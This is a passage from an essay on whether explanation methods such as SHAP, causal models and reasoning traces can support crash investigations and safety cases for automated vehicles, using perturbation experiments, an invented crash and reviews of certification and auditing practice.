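That judgement depends on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues assume that a standard requiring causal evidence requires answers to Pearl's intervention and counterfactual questions. An engineer could instead read such a clause as requiring a well-reasoned account of how the failure happened, and the researchers accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their argument is somewhat circular, since criteria written in Pearl's terms will favour Pearl's models. Some of the criteria, including those for measured effects, common causes and root causes, also go beyond the wording of the clauses. Still, the clause about a chain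 from trigger to error is fairly explicit, and a ranked list does not meet it on any reading.

A good score also shows only that a method produces the right kind of output. A causal model with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still satisfy the criterion for a directed chain. To see how the methods behave in practice, the researchers took 1,996 clips of real driving and added seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths: brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. They ran an Nvidia driving model on the altered clips and measured how far its planned path shifted.

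Of the seven disturbances, the fitted causal model detected only brightness, darkness and noise. With a looser statistical threshold it also detected fog, but still not motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. Comparing the path with and without each disturbance showed effects from all seven.

Priyadershi and colleagues themselves added the disturbances to the clips, so comparing the two versions is an experiment, much like a removal test. They describe the comparison as a correlational method that can outperform a weak causal one, but the better lesson is that direct intervention outperformed a causal model fitted to the data afterwards.

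Identifying the disturbance from its later effects worked less well. A system that tried this was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%). An investigator faces the same task after a crash, when nobody has a record of what went wrong.

In one clip, extra brightness moved the planned path by more than 32 m as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the reasoning trace did not change. SHAP was limited because it explained a separate model that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path changes. Reasoning traces were not much better as a warning of disturbances. Some part of the trace changed in only 48.4% of the runs in the quarter of disturbed runs with the largest path changes.

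### If the disturbances were other road users

All seven disturbances affect the sensors. Unlike fog, a driver close behind reacts when the ego vehicle brakes. A causal model without time steps would need arrows in both directions between the two vehicles, which the usual kind of causal model does not allow. To avoid this, the model would need separate variables for the following car at 0.5 s, at 1.3 s and so on.

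Common causes would also become a bigger problem. A red light makes several cars slow down together, so someone reading the logs could wrongly conclude that one driver's braking caused another's. The Nvidia experiment avoided this problem because the researchers decided when to add fog, and nothing in the scene could influence both the fog and the path.

Two more differences would affect the test itself. The experiment applied one kind of disturbance at a time, but road users often act together, or any one of them would have the same effect alone, like the two vans that each hid the pedestrian. Every clip also has the same seven possible disturbances, while one street may have two road users and the next thirty, so researchers could not simply fit one fixed set of variables.

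Removal tests would make other explanation methods easier to check, because they would provide a known answer. Engineers could repeat the Nvidia experiment, adding and removing cars and pedestrians and recording which ones changed the plan. They could then test whether SHAP, a causal model and a reasoning trace identify the same ones. The result might raise or lower the methods' practical value, but a ranked list would still not show the chain of causes leading to the plan.

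### One claim from the invented crash

Suppose the manufacturer had claimed in its safety case that "a vehicle following behind does not prevent the car from braking in time for a pedestrian", and had cited 1,000 simulated crossings without a collision as evidence. Suppose also that the results were all genuine, but no simulation had put another car within 15 m of the rear bumper. The results would then support a claim about braking for pedestrians, but not the claim that a following vehicle makes no difference.

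After the crash, an assessor should not accept the logged reason for waiting without testing it, because the car with the slow detector logged the same reason. The removal test shows that the car behind caused the delay, since the ego vehicle brakes in time when that car is removed.

This finding disproves the claim, which makes it a rebuttal, or what safety engineers call a defeater. It also shows what the manufacturer can change, because the rule that adds 0.8 s is a necessary set on its own.

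Removing the rule lets the ego vehicle stop in time, but the safety case now needs a claim about the risk to people in the vehicle behind. A driver 10 m back who takes 1.0 s to respond to the brake lights would hit the ego vehicle at about 5.3 m/s. The manufacturer has to argue explicitly that this risk is more acceptable than hitting a pedestrian at 9.1 m/s, which seems easy to defend. It could instead keep the rule and limit the speed beside parked vans to 9.9 m/s. At that speed, the ego vehicle would have stopped in time for this pedestrian even with the late braking.

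| Part of the safety case | Before the crash | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A following vehicle does not prevent timely braking | The same, with a separate claim about the risk of rear-end collisions |
| Evidence | 1,000 crossings with nobody close behind | Crossings with following cars at a range of distances and driver reaction times |
| Explanation | None needed, since no test failed | Removal test: 1.3 s with the car behind, 0.5 s without |
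| Remaining risk | Not stated | Rear-end impact if the driver behind reacts slowly |
| Indicator | Collisions with pedestrians | Any rerun in which deleting the following car brings braking forward by more than 0.1 s |

The new indicator would work without a crash. Each month, the manufacturer could rerun a sample of hard-braking events with the following car deleted. One clear change in timing would show that the claim was false again, perhaps because a later software update had brought the delay back. Waymo's school-bus recall shows why such checks matter, since violations continued after the repair.

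### Readers' satisfaction is not evidence of truth

A company might also offer evidence that passengers or members of the public found its explanations convincing. The problem with this evidence is that people may not judge whether an explanation is complete separately from whether it is satisfying. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 382 people whether explanations written by 54 others were satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The three answers were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one quality score.

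The best predictor of that score was how far the explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. It also best predicted whether people thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. Longer explanations scored higher too. Telling the writers that the car was self-driving, rather than just a car, made no significant difference.

Raters in the study watched a short animation, so they could judge only whether an explanation fitted what they saw. Nobody in the study could check it against a planner's decisions. In one scene, a car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. An explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "it just followed the directions" scored 2.06. The higher-rated explanation is more informative, but it would have scored just as well if the car had stopped because of a fault.

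For the invented crash, the explanation "the car waited to protect the people behind it" gives a purpose and sounds considerate. Readers would probably like it just as much if the real cause was a slow detector. A manufacturer could also raise its ratings by adding a purpose and a few more words to its explanations, without running another test.

Gyevnar and colleagues, on the other hand, reasonably criticise researchers who measure only how faithful an explanation is to the algorithm, because readers with different backgrounds may understand it differently. An adequate explanation has to be both true and usable. User ratings are decent evidence that people can use an explanation, but the safety case needs separate evidence that it is true, such as a removal test or an edit test on a reasoning trace.

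### What certifiers and auditors check

Certifiers may not be able to catch a false explanation. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. Two of them said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, and that no process exists for checking whether the evidence is correct.

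That division of labour made more sense for conventional products, where an honest manufacturer could usually vouch for its own test reports. With AI, an honest manufacturer can submit a false explanation without knowing it. Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision, and some give different results when repeated. Deliberate deception is even easier, because researchers have shown how to make established methods produce almost any explanation. Fresz and colleagues ask whether manufacturers should guarantee that such evidence is correct or certifiers should examine how it was produced. Having certifiers examine the process seems more realistic, though they would need much more expertise.

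The experts disagreed about how useful explanations are in certification. Some expected them to matter little compared with performance thresholds, and nearly all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability. Others had used explanations to find errors during development and wanted them included as one small piece of evidence among several. One argued that the only real explanation of a neural network's decision is its complete calculation, and that anything shorter is a justification after the fact. That standard is too strict for a crash investigation, because a removal test can establish that the car behind delayed the braking without anyone following every calculation.

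The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so their views may not represent certifiers elsewhere. But eight practitioners at Daimler Truck had similar trouble when Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked them to write and check requirements for explaining a driver-assistance feature. The participants did not agree on what an explanation was, and struggled to write testable requirements. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help a user. These are early results from one company, but an assessor has nothing to measure if the requirements are vague.

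Operators have begun to bring in outside auditors. Waymo (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that it uses to decide whether its system is ready for the road. Later that year, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme, in what Waymo (2025) calls an industry first. The auditors reviewed how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. According to Waymo, the programme conformed to an industry guide to assessing safety cases and to the international standard ISO 15026-2.

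This is useful evidence that Waymo has a disciplined process, but weaker evidence that a particular claim about its cars is true. Waymo's account does not mention the auditors rerunning any software. TÜV SÜD also audited the remote assistance programme, including a site visit of several days, and found that it followed industry practice. About two months after Waymo announced the results, a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. An audit of training and procedures cannot rule out one wrong answer, but the safety case should include a claim about what the car does when it receives one.

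UL 4600 does not close this gap either. Its assessor must be independent but can work for the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in 2021 by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to show the safety case to the public or any outside body.

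### What assessors still need

None of these requirements specifies how often a method may identify the wrong cause. On motorway recordings, about 71% of the causal links reported by Howard and colleagues' twin-world method were correct. If an investigation reported three causes, each with a 71% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.71³, or about 36%. That may be acceptable for choosing which hazards to study next, but not for deciding whether to punish a company or close an investigation. Regulators could set different error limits for these purposes, with separate limits for false causes and missed ones.

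Calculating those error rates requires scenes in which the right answer is certain. Engineers can create them by planting a rule in a planner, as Guo and colleagues did with the planner that brakes for mailboxes, and then asking investigators who do not know the rule to explain the car's behaviour. A useful collection would include pairs of causes that can replace each other, a van that matters only because it blocks the view, a log that gives a false reason, and traffic that reacts to the car. Without a shared collection, each research team chooses its own scenes and its own definition of a correct answer, so their scores are hard to compare.

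After the Uber and Cruise crashes, the manufacturers ran the revised software and reported the results themselves. A better rule would require the manufacturer to keep everything needed for a rerun and let an outside assessor choose the threshold and which road users to remove. The assessor could do this on the manufacturer's premises, so the manufacturer would not have to release its source code.
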